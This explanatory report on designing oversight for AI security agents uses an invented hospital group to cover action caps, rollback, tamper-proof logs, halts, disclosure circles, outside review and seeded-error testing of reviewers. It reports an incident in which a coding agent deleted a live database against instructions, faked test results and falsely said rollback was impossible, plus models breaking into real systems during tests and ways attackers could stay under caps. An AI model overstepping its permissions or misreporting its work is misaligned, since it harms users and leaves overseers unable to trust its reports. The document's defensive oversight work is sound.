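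The group also needs a log that the agent can't alter. Vallabhaneni and colleagues use one that accepts new entries but no changes to old ones, and sign it cryptographically so that tampering can be detected. Each entry records the time, the state of the network, the action and the version of the software that chose it.

The last part is a halt that works from outside the AI system. The hospital group could disable the agent's account in the software that isolates machines, which works even if the agent doesn't respond to a command to stop. Ghanem would also let a simple, independent program trigger the halt, provided a person sets its thresholds and is accountable for them. A halt doesn't reverse earlier actions, so the owner must decide what happens to laptops that are already offline.

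### The hospital group's envelope for isolating machines

All the values in this table are invented.

| Part | Limit |
|---|---|
| Permission | Isolate and reconnect office laptops, and only when two sources of evidence agree |
| Protected systems | Servers, medical equipment, shared ward computers, the SOC's own machines and on-call doctors' laptops |
| Expiry | A laptop reconnects after 4 hours unless an analyst extends the isolation |
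| Caps | 5 laptops per incident, 10 in any hour, 3 in one department at once, 25 in the whole group at once |
| First release | A new version acts on 20 laptops in the IT department for two days before it acts on any others |
| Rollback | One command reconnects any number of laptops within 10 minutes; staff test it monthly |
| Log | Separate storage, where the agent can add entries but not change or delete them |
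| Halt | The supervisor on duty can disable the agent's account within 60 seconds |
| Owner | The medical director signs the envelope, which lapses after 90 days |

When the AI reaches the hourly cap, it must ask the supervisor before isolating any more laptops until the hour has passed. If it has 25 laptops isolated at once, it can no longer isolate anything without approval until the supervisor restores that permission.

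The hourly cap should be high enough that ordinary work rarely reaches it. Eighty isolations a day average 3.3 an hour. If requests arrived at random, they would exceed a cap of ten about once every two months, while a cap of five would interrupt the supervisor in about three hours of every day. Real alarms cluster in working hours, so the group should check both figures against its own records.

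Expiry also carries a risk, because a laptop that no analyst has checked may still be infected when it reconnects. The AI can isolate it again if the evidence is still there, and the second isolation counts towards the caps.

The limits should state clearly which actions run without approval. Vallabhaneni and colleagues write in one place that a person must approve every change to infrastructure, and in another that reversible containment runs automatically. A supervisor on a night shift shouldn't have to work out which statement applies.

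### A false alarm on 300 laptops

Suppose that at 09:00 a faulty detection rule mistakes a routine update for malware on 300 office laptops. Both sources of evidence agree because they report the same update. The AI opens a separate incident for each laptop, so the limit of five per incident doesn't help either.

Without the other caps, the AI isolates all 300 within a few minutes. The supervisor finds out when staff start calling the helpdesk, then needs 45 minutes to work out that the rule is wrong. At the earlier made-up figure of $300 per wrong isolation, the mistake costs $90,000, or more if some departments have no working laptops left.

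With a cap of 10 an hour, the AI isolates 10 laptops and must request approval to isolate the eleventh. The supervisor gets that request while the other 290 laptops are still working. After the same 45 minutes, the supervisor withdraws the rule and reconnects the 10 laptops, and the mistake has cost $3,000.

This depends on someone responding. *Most companies count AI agents as insiders* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports on a survey of 600 security chiefs by the vendor Trellix, in which detecting and responding to insider risk from AI agents took 15 hours on average. That figure covers more than mistaken isolations, but it suggests that an hourly cap could renew many times before anyone responds. The table shows how many of the 300 laptops the AI would isolate. It leaves out the department cap and the day's ordinary isolations.

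| Supervisor acts after | No cap | 10 an hour | 10 an hour and 25 at once |
|---|---|---|---|
| 45 minutes | 300 | 10 | 10 |
| 15 hours | 300 | 150 | 25 |

An hourly cap only slows a mistake down. The limit of 25 stops it, because the AI then needs approval for every further isolation.

Caps also slow the response to a real attack. Suppose that 300 laptops are infected and that the supervisor takes five minutes to lift the cap, during which the attack causes another $500,000 of damage. The cap saves $87,000 when such an alarm is false, so it is worth having only if fewer than about 15% of these mass alarms are real. A cheaper first step would help whether the alarm is real or false. While the supervisor decides, the AI could stop the remaining 290 laptops from connecting to each other but leave their link to the patient records open.

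### Three failures and the limits they lacked

On 19 July 2024 CrowdStrike sent out a faulty update that crashed more than eight million devices, according to Computer Weekly's *CrowdStrike blames outage on content configuration update*. The update was automated, but no AI decided to send it. It contained fixed rules for recognising attacks, which CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) describes as separate from the AI in the same product.

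The rules were written for 21 pieces of information about each event, but the program on customers' machines supplied only 20. Earlier rules had accepted any value in the 21st position, so the program had never needed to read it. One of the new rules required a particular value there, so the program tried to read the missing 21st value and Windows crashed. CrowdStrike's automatic checker had passed the update because it was also designed for 21.

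The missing limit was a requirement to release the update to a small group of machines first. Updated machines crashed the next time Windows reported a certain kind of communication between programs, so testing on a few thousand machines would probably have revealed the fault quickly. CrowdStrike withdrew the update after 78 minutes, but many machines could no longer start properly and needed repair by hand. Ten days after the update, about 99% of CrowdStrike's Windows sensors were online. The company now releases such updates to successively larger groups, checks the results between stages, and lets customers choose when and where they receive them.

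In April 2025 Entra ID, Microsoft's login service, locked people at many organisations out of their accounts. Administrators suspected a new component called MACE Credential Revocation, Apostol (2025) reports in *Microsoft Entra Lockouts Spark Concern Over New Security Feature Rollout*. Microsoft's support staff gave a different explanation, quoted in Office 365 for IT Pros' *An Account Blocked by MACE Credential Revocation* (2025). They said Microsoft had found that it was mistakenly storing some users' refresh tokens, which keep people signed in, and had cancelled them as a precaution. While doing so, it accidentally generated alerts that the users' credentials might have leaked.

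That is probably the cause, although some details don't fit. Microsoft dated the alerts to 20 April, but the Office 365 article's writer lost access on the 19th. The audit log shows that MACE had forced the writer to sign in again, so administrators were right that it played a part. TechRadar's *A Microsoft Entra security update is locking users out of their accounts* adds that customers received different explanations.

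The false alerts locked people out because software acted on them automatically, apparently under policies that block risky accounts. Apostol relays a forum report from one provider that had about a third of its accounts locked within an hour. Microsoft's statement doesn't identify a missing limit, but a cap on automatic locks would have limited the damage whatever caused the alerts. A milder response might also have worked. The Office 365 writer considers a leaked password a minor problem where strong multi-factor authentication protects the account, so the hospital group could ask for a second proof of identity before locking anyone out.

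The third failure, the coding agent's database deletion mentioned earlier, did involve a decision by an AI, though not in a SOC. Jason Lemkin, founder of the software community SaaStr, was trying out the agent, made by Replit, in July 2025. According to the AI Incident Database's *SaaStr* entry, the agent had received repeated instructions to change nothing. It reportedly also produced fake test results and wrongly claimed that rollback was impossible. Lemkin recovered the data himself, according to Fortune (2025).

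The agent's permissions were too broad. It could write to the live database, and the only safeguard was an instruction not to. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, announced automatic separation of development and live databases, better rollback, and a mode in which the agent can only plan. The agent's false report about rollback is also a good reason to keep a separate log and have staff who know how to restore the data without the agent's help.

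### Harm that rollback cannot undo

A fair objection to envelopes is that reversing an action doesn't reverse its effects. If the AI disconnects a pharmacist's laptop from the network while a drug order is going through, staff can reconnect it in a minute, but the order may never have arrived.

Ghanem would keep any action out of the envelope if nobody can reverse it in time. Even isolating laptops carries some risk, which the owner has to accept knowingly. At the 99% precision that Microsoft reports for its own software, 72 of the 7,200 isolations would be wrong, at a cost of $21,600. Reviewing all 7,200 first would cost about $29,000 in analysts' time at the invented salary, not counting the harm from delay. At 90% precision, the wrong isolations would cost $216,000, so the owner needs the group's own precision figure before signing.

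Few organisations seem to have practised recovering from an agent's mistake. Krista Case of theCUBE Research, an analyst firm, interviewed 25 technology and security leaders. Faye (2026), in *Human in the loop is not yet an AI agent recovery plan*, reports that 19 of them had agents in production and that none of the 19 let agents take high-risk actions without a person involved. But only four of the 25 had tested their response to an AI or agent incident, and 11 acknowledged that they could not fully reconstruct what an agent had done across their systems. The count of four includes partial exercises, according to SiliconANGLE's *AI cyber resilience and the trust gap* (2026).

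These organisations appear to rely on approval to prevent mistakes, but approvers let some through, so the organisations also need a way to recover. Case examined whether an organisation whose agent had taken a wrong action with legitimate permissions could establish what the agent did, trace the effects on other systems, and restore the business processes that depended on them. In the pharmacist's case, the log would show the isolation, but someone would still have to compare the orders sent with the orders received and re-enter the missing ones. The hospital group's monthly rollback test should therefore include a check of the work that the isolation interrupted.

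Twenty-five interviews can't establish how common the problem is, but other surveys have similar findings. *AI Incident Response Readiness Lags Behind AI Adoption, ISACA Finds* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that 71% of organisations had not run exercises for AI incidents, according to ISACA, an association for IT auditors and security staff. A June 2026 press release carried by AAP describes a study in which only 30% had robust, tested ways to roll back an agent's harmful actions. Rubrik research cited by the Cloud Security Alliance found that 88% of security leaders wanted an undo button for agents, though Rubrik sells recovery software and so benefits from that finding.

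### Attackers who trigger the blocking

An attacker can turn automatic defences against the hospital, for example by deliberately failing logins until doctors are locked out of their accounts. Elastic's *Microsoft Entra ID Excessive Account Lockouts Detected* describes a rule that raises an alarm when many such lockouts occur. An attacker might also put a harmless file that resembles malware on hundreds of the hospital group's laptops so that the AI disconnects them.

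The envelope limits what the attacker gains. The AI can't act on the protected systems, and it needs approval to act on more than 10 laptops in an hour. The attacker might use up the cap on purpose so that the AI has to wait for approval before responding to a real attack on an eleventh laptop. By then the supervisor would have a request showing that something unusual was happening, and could raise the cap or halt the AI.

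A patient attacker could stay below the caps. If every ordinary isolation lasts four hours, about 13 laptops are offline at any time, so the caps leave room for about 12 more. An attacker could keep 12 more offline by triggering three isolations an hour, or 72 a day. The group's daily check of 12 automatic actions would include about three of these on average, so an analyst would probably notice the pattern within days. Keeping the exact caps secret makes such an attack harder to plan.

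The group can also choose responses that are harder for an attacker to use against it. If someone is guessing a doctor's password, blocking the address the guesses come from does less harm to the doctor than locking the account. An attacker with many addresses can get round the block, so the group may still need account locks, which should be short and have their own cap.

### Envelopes that widen unnoticed

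An envelope can grow through small exceptions that each seem reasonable, and success encourages people to make them. CrowdStrike released its faulty 2024 update partly because it trusted its automatic checker and because four earlier sets of rules of the same type had worked. A hospital whose AI has gone six months without a serious mistake will be tempted to drop the two-day trial for new versions.

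Permissions can also spread without anyone deciding to widen the limits. Jones (2026), in *Security teams increasingly outflanked by AI agents*, reports a warning that the accounts used by software are multiplying beyond what existing systems can track. In research by the Cloud Security Alliance, 59% of organisations monitored their agents mostly at intervals, so an extra permission could go unnoticed until the next check.

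Ghanem proposes treating every widening of the envelope as a formal decision and recording who made it. The hospital group could make the whole envelope expire every 90 days and require two people to approve any change. But these rules only cover changes that someone declares, so a simple program outside the agent's control should compare the agent's actual permissions with the signed envelope every night and remove any that the envelope doesn't allow.

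Even that comparison misses changes in how the machines are used. Suppose a ward starts viewing X-rays on office laptops because its shared computers are slow. The envelope still describes them as "office laptops" and the agent's permissions haven't changed, but wrongly isolating one can now delay a patient's treatment. The software can't detect this from a list of machine names, so the owner has to ask each department what it uses its laptops for before signing again.

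## Limit who knows, and add an outside check

The invented hospital group's envelope works better if attackers don't know its exact caps. But the analysts on duty have to know them, or they won't understand why the AI has stopped and is asking for approval. *Need-to-know* is the rule that sensitive information goes only to people whose task requires it. To apply it, the group can ask whether a person would do anything differently if they knew. If not, that person doesn't need the information.

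### Flaws, suspects and defences

An unpatched vulnerability is a software flaw that nobody has repaired yet. Only people who can repair it or protect machines in the meantime need to know about it, and many of them work for the manufacturer, not the hospital. If an AI found the flaw, it may not stay secret for long, because somebody else with a similar model may find it too.

An investigation of an employee needs a smaller circle, perhaps one analyst, one person from human resources and a lawyer. A nurse who learns that she is a suspect could delete evidence, and gossip could ruin her reputation even if she is innocent. But such a small circle would also help a director who wants to find out which nurse talked to a journalist. So someone the director can't dismiss should know that each investigation exists and why it began. The nurse under investigation also has to see the evidence eventually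 so that she can respond to it.

Details of the defences, such as caps and detection rules, are harder to keep secret because many people use them every day. But leaking them is less serious than permanently damaging a nurse's reputation, because the group can change a cap in minutes. It should choose caps that would still limit the damage if an attacker knew them. Everyone at the hospital should know that software may isolate their laptop and whom to ring if it does, but they don't need to know the caps.

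### Widening the circle in steps

In a staged disclosure, groups learn of a problem one after another, and each receives only the information it needs to act. Suppose the hospital group's AI finds a flaw in its X-ray storage software, which other hospitals also use. The times in this table are invented.

| When | Who learns of it | What they receive |
|---|---|---|
| Day 0 | Two analysts and the accountable owner | Everything, including the input that triggers the flaw |
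| Day 1, after an analyst confirms the flaw | The manufacturer's security team | The same, with a deadline of 90 days for a repair |
| Day 1 | The staff who run the image server | A temporary setting that blocks the attack, and a warning not to remove it |
| Day 5 | The national cyber agency and other hospitals' security teams | The temporary setting and how urgent it is |
| When the manufacturer has a repair | Every customer | The repair and the severity of the flaw |
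| 30 days later | The public | A technical description |

The group should move faster if attackers start using the flaw, the details leak or the manufacturer misses the deadline. If attackers already know about the flaw, keeping it secret mainly stops the other hospitals from protecting themselves. The repair can also reveal the flaw, because an attacker can compare the old and new versions of the software. The 30 days give hospitals time to install the repair before the description makes an attack even easier.

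### Too few people to repair what the AI finds

A false report wastes the time of the people who fix flaws, so somebody should check each finding before sending it. For an ordinary software flaw, an analyst can run the triggering input on a clean copy of the latest version, check whether an attacker could reach the faulty code in normal use, and search for earlier reports of the same flaw.

Findings about encryption can be harder to check. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) describes two: an attack that significantly weakens a signature scheme called HAWK, and a new way to attack a reduced version of AES, a widely used cipher. If an attack forges signatures, a reviewer can run it and see whether the forgeries pass. A reviewer may be unable to test a claim that an attack needs fewer steps than earlier ones, because even the faster attack would take too long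 to run. A computer can check a proof of such a claim, but an expert still has to confirm that the proof is of the right statement.

AI can easily find flaws faster than people can do this work. Anthropic keeps a public ledger of flaws that its AI has found. *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (Infosecurity Magazine, 2026) reported that the security firm VulnCheck had counted 217 flaws marked as fixed and 4,866 more that Anthropic had reported to the software's maintainers. About 4% of the total had been fixed. Experts in DARPA's contest needed roughly 45 minutes to check the repairs for one flaw. If a maintainer needed that long just to read each outstanding report, the reading would take about 3,650 hours, or nearly two years of full-time work for one person.

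The counts don't show what caused the delay. Some reports may be recent, and some maintainers may have made repairs that the ledger doesn't yet include. The most likely cause is a shortage of people who can do the repairs. Strict secrecy makes this shortage worse if a maintainer can't show the report to anyone who could help.

A larger circle can even be safer if the extra people speed up the repair, because the flaw doesn't have to stay secret as long. Suppose attackers have a 10% chance of finding the flaw independently in any month, and each person in the circle has a 1% chance a year of leaking it (these figures are invented). If 10 people need a year to repair the flaw, attackers have a 74% chance of learning of it before then. If 20 people can repair it in three months, the chance falls to 31%, even though the larger circle is more likely to leak in any given month. If the 20 people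 also needed a year, the chance would be 77%, so the smaller circle would be slightly safer.

### The dispute over code-breaking research

Anthropic could publish its HAWK and AES findings in July 2026 because they affected no system in use. But other discoveries that year affected encryption in use and led to a dispute over how many people should work on such problems.

*The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026) reports that the AI companies and the Trump administration had been talking privately since the summer. Anthropic, OpenAI and, to a lesser extent, Google told the National Security Agency (NSA), which makes and breaks codes for the US government, that they were making unexpectedly fast progress on mathematics that could help break encryption. The companies had not broken encryption, but thought they plausibly could with enough computing power.

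On 3 December the New York Times reported that the NSA had asked OpenAI and Anthropic some weeks earlier to pause this research. The agency also wanted any further work confined to a small team that coordinated closely with it, according to *NSA Asked OpenAI and Anthropic to Pause Cryptography Research, NYT Reports* (Faisal, 2026). VandeHei reports a similar request from the administration and adds that it is unclear whether all the companies complied. The NSA has since disputed these reports, according to *NSA says it isn't slowing AI* (Barrett, 2026), so it is not settled what the agency asked for.

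The reported reason for a pause was that some intelligence officials feared China could steal the work and use it to make its own progress, according to VandeHei, who notes that the companies are responsible for their own security. Theft could do damage even after everyone has changed their encryption, because new encryption doesn't protect messages that somebody has already copied. The NSA's advisory of 2 December, quoted in *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory* (Tsai, 2026), warns that adversaries already collect encrypted information to decrypt once they can.

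In their joint statement of 5 December, published by Anthropic (2026), the two companies confirmed that they had separately found weaknesses in some of the encryption that protects the internet and had reported them to the government. They announced no pause. They said they test their models' code-breaking ability before release to learn what the models can do, and argued that early discovery gives defenders time and that "American labs are not the only research labs". But they restricted access to the findings, tightened security around their most capable models, and withheld their methods and the exact dates of the discoveries. They also said they were adding safeguards to stop their models from helping to develop new attacks.

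The companies cited Shafi Goldwasser, a cryptographer at MIT and winner of the Turing Award. *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography* (Goldwasser, 2026) supports careful disclosure, particularly when defenders need time to prepare, but opposes slowing the research. She argues that encryption became strong through decades of open attempts to break it, and that nobody can assume discoveries will stay inside one country or a few companies. Her argument doesn't depend on who makes it, though she co-founded a company that sells encryption products, and the AI companies also have an interest in continuing their research.

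The discoveries support her second point. If two companies separately found weaknesses within months, a third group could probably do so too, and stopping the American work would deprive defenders of their warning. A pause makes more sense for the later step of turning a known weakness into a working attack, which adds less to the warning and would give a thief much more. Even so, a working attack can persuade people to replace their encryption when they would otherwise put it off. It isn't publicly known which kind of work the NSA's reported request covered.

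Limiting the work to a small team is different from pausing it, because the team could keep looking for weaknesses while fewer people had access to the results. The risk is that the team would lack the outside experts most likely to notice a mistake.

### What people outside the circle could work out

The government disclosed the discovery in stages. Martin (2026) reports in *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research* that Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) learned of it from its American partner through classified channels. The internet company Cloudflare also received a briefing, and its chief executive, Matthew Prince, wrote that he couldn't yet share all the details. The public received mostly advice. Otto (2026) reports in *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption* that officials saw no immediate threat but wanted national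 security systems to move faster to *post-quantum* encryption, which should also withstand future quantum computers.

This gave most organisations something useful to do without telling attackers where to look. But the advice came two days after Anthropic published unrelated research on possible weaknesses in post-quantum encryption, and many people confused the two. Johnson (2026), in *OpenAI, Anthropic say their nonpublic cryptography research presents no ‘immediate threat’*, describes the disclosure as messy. Neither the companies nor the US government named the affected standards, and people online speculated that banks were days or weeks from being vulnerable.

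The urgency of the problem was also hard to judge. OpenAI and Anthropic plan to replace their own encryption by the first half of 2027, while the NCSC kept its end-of-2030 deadline for the highest-priority systems. The invented hospital group couldn't judge which date suited it better without knowing what the weakness was. A short public statement of which systems to replace first would have helped, although even that might have pointed attackers to the weakness.

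### A reviewer inside the circle

Outsiders can rely more safely on a small group's conclusions if an independent reviewer has seen the evidence. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models, has done such a review for Anthropic, which publishes a report on its models' risks but keeps a fuller version private.

In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed the private version for METR in October. Anthropic had concluded that the risk of its models causing a catastrophe by acting against people's intentions was low. The reviewers' best guess was that this was right, but mainly because the models weren't capable enough, rather than because of Anthropic's safeguards or training. After seeing examples missing from the public version, they thought Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence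 suggested. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment".

Someone reading only the public version might therefore have reached the right conclusion but trusted the monitoring too much. This matters because, as the models improve, their limited capability will stop being a reason for comfort.

The review had limits. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted it, though it made no redactions and METR changed none of its conclusions. The reviewers also worked only from Anthropic's report, so they could judge its reasoning but couldn't search the original records for incidents it had left out.

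Sharing original records with an outside reviewer can expose missed problems even before the reviewer reads them. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that the company searched about 141,000 records of its models' work and found three cases in which the models had broken into real systems during tests. While gathering records to share with METR, staff found a set that the search had missed, which contained a fourth case from seven months earlier. Anthropic then searched 481 million records and found no others as serious.

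Anthropic says in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it can't publish everything because some information would help malicious people or is commercially sensitive. In October it began to give METR much wider access. Сизов (2026), in *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників*, reports that six METR researchers received company laptops and roughly the same access as Anthropic's own risk assessors. Anthropic gave up its veto and can require redactions only in narrow categories fixed in advance. METR may say publicly whether it thinks a redaction is justified.

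In November, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) reported that the reviewers again agreed the risk of catastrophe was low, but thought Anthropic's models had plausibly crossed one of the company's early-warning thresholds. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the reviewers had found most informative. Anthropic said the redactions were meant to avoid helping other AI developers, and METR was still able to publish its main conclusions. But much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, so other experts might have read it differently if they had seen it.

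### Checks the hospital group could use

The hospital group could do something similar for its investigations of employees by having a *cleared* outside reviewer, one it has vetted for access, read every case file. If each person again has a 1% chance of leaking per year, adding the reviewer to a circle of three raises the yearly chance of a leak from 3.0% to 3.9%. That increase seems acceptable in exchange for having one person in the circle who doesn't work for the director.

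The reviewer needs a record that the investigators can't rewrite. Each night, software could calculate a fingerprint of the log, a short code that changes if anyone alters even one character, and send it to the reviewer. The fingerprint reveals nothing about the cases. When the reviewer later opens the log, they can repeat the calculation, and if the codes match, nobody has changed the log since that night. A match doesn't show that the log was complete to begin with, so the security software, rather than the investigators, should write the entries.

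Investigators also need a way to report a concern without the director's permission, for example to the reviewer or a named board member. Without one, an analyst who objects to a search must either keep quiet or break the secrecy rules. Finally, each secret should expire on a set date unless someone outside the investigation renews it and records why. The group might use 30 days for an investigation, so that nurses don't remain secret suspects for years because nobody closed the file. OpenAI and Anthropic set no public date for releasing the details of their discoveries, which makes it harder to tell whether the secrecy is temporary.

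The reviewer should also check what the group eventually tells people. When METR (2026) reviewed an earlier Anthropic report in March, it expected the company to make the public version match the revised draft METR had read. METR promised to update its review if any changes materially affected its opinion. Without such a promise, an organisation could publish a different account from the one it showed the reviewer.

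### Hidden mistakes and concentrated power

Critics of secrecy argue that it hides mistakes and gives too much power to the few people who know. Hinchcliffe (2026), in *The New Crypto Wars*, warns against "a permanent monopoly over discovery" in encryption and calls for open foundations and accountable institutions. VandeHei supports cooperation between the companies and the government, but reports that the NSA examines unreleased models more closely than the public knows. He compares this to a secret regulatory regime and writes that the administration has rejected or pulled back several models. The public can't judge whether those decisions were sensible or whether the administration treated every company alike.

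Outside review is better at finding hidden mistakes than at limiting concentrated power. METR's involvement revealed at least one of Anthropic's mistakes, but a reviewer who finds a problem may have no power to fix it. SE Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that METR has too few staff, isn't independent enough, and only has authority that Anthropic can take away. METR acknowledges that some of its staff have strong social ties to people at AI companies.

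SE Gyges wrote this in September, before Anthropic gave up its veto and METR published its November findings. Those findings weaken the claim that METR can't be a meaningful check, because METR disagreed with Anthropic in public and disclosed that most of its best evidence was missing. The point about authority still holds, since METR can't reverse the decisions it criticises.

The hospital group can strengthen its reviewer's position by having the board appoint the reviewer and making the board the only body that can end the contract. The board could also let the reviewer suspend an investigation until the board has looked at it. The director who wants to find the journalist's source would then have to persuade someone outside the hospital's management before an analyst opened the nurse's mail. The board may want the source's name too, so before the first case begins, the contract should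 guarantee the reviewer's right to go to the data protection regulator.

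## Test the oversight and decide when to change it

The hypothetical hospital group's outside reviewer can read every approval in the log, but an entry looks the same whether the analyst studied the request or clicked without reading it. The group therefore has to test its oversight. Ghanem proposes an indicator for each condition of good review, and the table has adapted versions of five of these indicators.

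| Measure | Bad reading | How people can game it |
|---|---|---|
| Catch rate on seeded errors (known mistakes planted in the work) | Below what the decision needs, or falling during a shift | Warn colleagues, or learn what planted cases look like |
| Override rate, compared with the AI's known error rate | Nobody refuses anything, although the AI is sometimes wrong | Refuse a few requests at random |
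| Median review time | Well below what a competent review takes, or no longer for hard cases than for easy ones | Leave the request open while doing something else |
| Disagreement recorded before the AI's verdict appears | Almost none, or reviewers switch from right answers to the AI's wrong ones | Find out the verdict first, or enter the same answer every time |
| Time to halt in a drill | Longer than the harm takes to spread | Announce the drill, or start the clock late |

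### Reading the measures

The override rate is the share of the AI's proposals that reviewers refuse. A rate of zero is a clear warning, but other rates are harder to interpret. Suppose 1% of proposals are wrong, and a reviewer catches 80% of those but also refuses 5% of the correct ones. The override rate is 0.01 × 0.8 + 0.99 × 0.05, or about 5.8%. A reviewer who refused every 17th proposal without reading any would have nearly the same rate. ICO's *Human review*, guidance from the UK's data protection regulator, tells organisations to log the reasons for each override. Those reasons make random refusals easier to spot.

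The group should also calculate the rate separately for each kind of verdict, because the overall rate can look healthy even when analysts never change one kind. The University of South Florida's analysts changed a third of their agent's verdicts, but none of the 38 "benign" verdicts.

Review time is a better guide to how well someone is reviewing than how busy or confident they seem. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) gave 36 people six small programming tasks each to complete with an AI agent. In two of the six, the agent's code had a defect that passed the automatic checks. Participants fixed the defect in only 28 of 71 of these tasks. They averaged 10.8 minutes on tasks where they fixed it and 5.8 minutes where they missed it, though some of the extra time probably went into the repair.

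Participants who fixed the defect also spent more of the task not typing (62% of the time, compared with about 43% for the others). A manager who counts keystrokes could therefore mistake careful reading for idleness. Asking reviewers how sure they are wouldn't help much either, because participants rated their confidence at 4 or 5 out of 5 on 79% of the tasks where they missed the defect.

If reviewers catch 70 of 100 planted errors before they see the AI's verdict but only 55 afterwards (invented figures), seeing the verdict has made them miss 15 more errors. The software should timestamp and lock the first answer so that nobody can enter or change it after seeing the verdict.

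In ISACA's *Preview of AI Pulse Poll 2026* (2026), 56% of more than 3,400 professionals didn't know how long their organisation would take to halt its AI after a security incident, and 32% thought it could do so within an hour. ISACA also reports that only 12% had a documented shutdown process that their organisation tests regularly. An hour would be far too long to stop the faulty rule that isolated 300 laptops within minutes. Drills should measure time from the start of the simulated fault, because noticing the fault may take much longer than disabling the agent's account.

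### Planting errors that people believe

A planted error gives the group a case where it already knows the right answer. The software that carries out isolations has to recognise the planted request and do nothing if an analyst approves it.

The group needs many such cases. If reviewers catch 16 of 20 planted errors, their true catch rate could plausibly be anywhere from 56% to 94%, so the group couldn't tell whether the reviewers meet the 62% required for the patient-records server. If they catch 80 of 100, the range narrows to between 71% and 87%.

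Planting many errors a day distorts the measured catch rate, because people find a larger share of targets when targets are common. *Using Eye Movements to Understand how Security Screeners Search for Threats* describes studies in which people missed more targets when 2% of cases contained one than when 50% did. If 1% of the group's 60 daily requests are wrong, planting one error a day raises the share to about 2.6%, and collecting 100 results takes over three months. Planting ten a day takes ten days, but about 15% of requests would then be wrong, and the catch rate would probably be higher than on an ordinary day.

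Reviewers may also recognise the planted cases. Many airports test screeners by inserting images of guns and bombs into X-ray pictures of passengers' belongings. Under EU rules, screeners who miss too many must retrain and pass a test. In *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?*, Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2022) asked 51 screeners to rate 600 such pictures from an airport where staff found 88% of the planted threats. The screeners judged that 34% of the pictures contained a visible flaw or an unlikely scene, such as a gun lying on top of a small purse. The 88% may therefore partly measure how well staff recognise fakes. The hospital group should base its planted errors on mistakes its AI has made. Reviewers may also find these harder to catch than invented ones, a difference the coincident-failure ratio measures.

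A leak can ruin the test. In April 2006, while government inspectors were secretly testing security at American airports, the Transportation Security Administration (TSA) emailed 388 of its staff a warning that described one of the testers and their trick of changing the date on a boarding pass. The DHS Office of Inspector General's *Investigation Concerning TSA's Compromise of Covert Testing Methods* (2009) found that at least 187 people received the email, although an official recalled it within 14 minutes. Nobody told the inspectors, who still had 11 airports to test. Good results could no longer show whether staff were alert or had been warned, though the TSA denied that the email had compromised the tests. At the hospital, someone outside the SOC should choose the planted cases and, as Ghanem recommends, keep them secret and change them regularly.

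The group should keep individual results out of appraisals. Analysts have more reason to warn each other about tests if a missed case affects their pay. Mitchell and colleagues would use misses to trigger a break, a change of task or retraining. They warn that such monitoring is workplace surveillance and that, under Goodhart's law, a measure tends to become less useful once people treat it as a target.

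Telling reviewers how they did may improve their work. Dissanayake and colleagues showed participants their results halfway through, and the share of hidden defects they fixed rose from 28% to 51%. Everyone got this feedback, so practice could explain the rise.

Any extra alertness may not last. Participants fixed 12 of 24 hidden defects that came straight after a visible failure, but only 1 of 11 when a task with correct code came in between. The numbers are small, but they are a reason to spread planted errors over the year rather than place them just after an obvious fault.

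### How many actions to audit

Suppose 1% of the AI's automatic actions are wrong and an auditor picks actions at random to check. Each one has a 0.99 chance of being correct, so the chance that all *n* are correct is 0.99^*n*. To have a 95% chance of including at least one error, the auditor needs

0.99^*n* ≤ 0.05, which means *n* ≥ ln 0.05 ÷ ln 0.99 ≈ 298.1.

The auditor must therefore check 299 actions, assuming they recognise every error they see. If they catch only 80% of errors, each check finds one with probability 0.008, and they must check 373. If only one action in a thousand is wrong, even an auditor who catches every error must check 2,995.

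The hospital group audits 12 of its 180 automatic actions a day, so it needs 25 days to audit 299. If the auditor misses nothing and finds no errors, the group has good evidence that no more than about 1% of its automatic actions are wrong, though 1% would be about 13 a week. The group should decide beforehand what error rate it can accept. The ICO asks organisations to document this, along with the sampling method and sample size.

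### Whether an audit can replace approval

Ghanem hypothesizes that sampled audit works better than approval at high volume. He would consider this refuted if approvers' catch rate did not fall as the volume rose.

Suppose the hospital group handled all 240 of its daily actions in one of these two ways. That would be 1,680 actions a week, about 17 of them wrong. The table compares a tired approver, who has 90 seconds per action, with an auditor, who takes five minutes. The catch rates are invented.

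| Arrangement | Actions checked | Catch rate | Errors found, on average | Chance of finding at least one | Hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approve everything | 1,680 | 20% | 3.4 | 97% | 42 |
| Audit a sample | 200 | 80% | 1.6 | 80% | 17 |
| Audit for as long as approval takes | 504 | 80% | 4.0 | 98% | 42 |

The audit of 200 actions finds fewer than half as many errors as the approver, so the hypothesis fails on those figures. It holds narrowly if the auditor gets the same 42 hours as the approver. It also holds for the 200-action audit if the approver is tired enough. For example, an approver who caught only 5% of errors, like the testers in Anthropic's study after 50 or more requests, would stop less than one of the 17 errors.

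Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, simulated the related choice of whether a reviewer should check all of a coding agent's 125 actions or only the riskiest. The simulated reviewer made no mistakes in the first 25 reviews, then became 2 percentage points less reliable with each further review, until reliability reached 20%. When the reviewer checked everything, 57% of dangerous actions got through, compared with 42% when the reviewer saw only the riskiest 64% of actions. This supports sending people fewer requests, but Turan assumed the effect of tiredness instead of measuring it, and the simulation included no audit. Anthropic reports that its automatic check matched or beat manual review on every measure it tested, but that check also acts before the command runs, so the result doesn't test an audit either.

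The number of errors found is also a poor measure of the harm prevented. The approver stops three wrong actions before they happen, while the auditor finds errors only after the laptops are offline. But the auditor has time to look for the cause. If one faulty rule is behind all 17 errors, correcting it prevents another 17 the next week. The approver's refusals could reveal the same rule, but only if somebody looks for a pattern across them.

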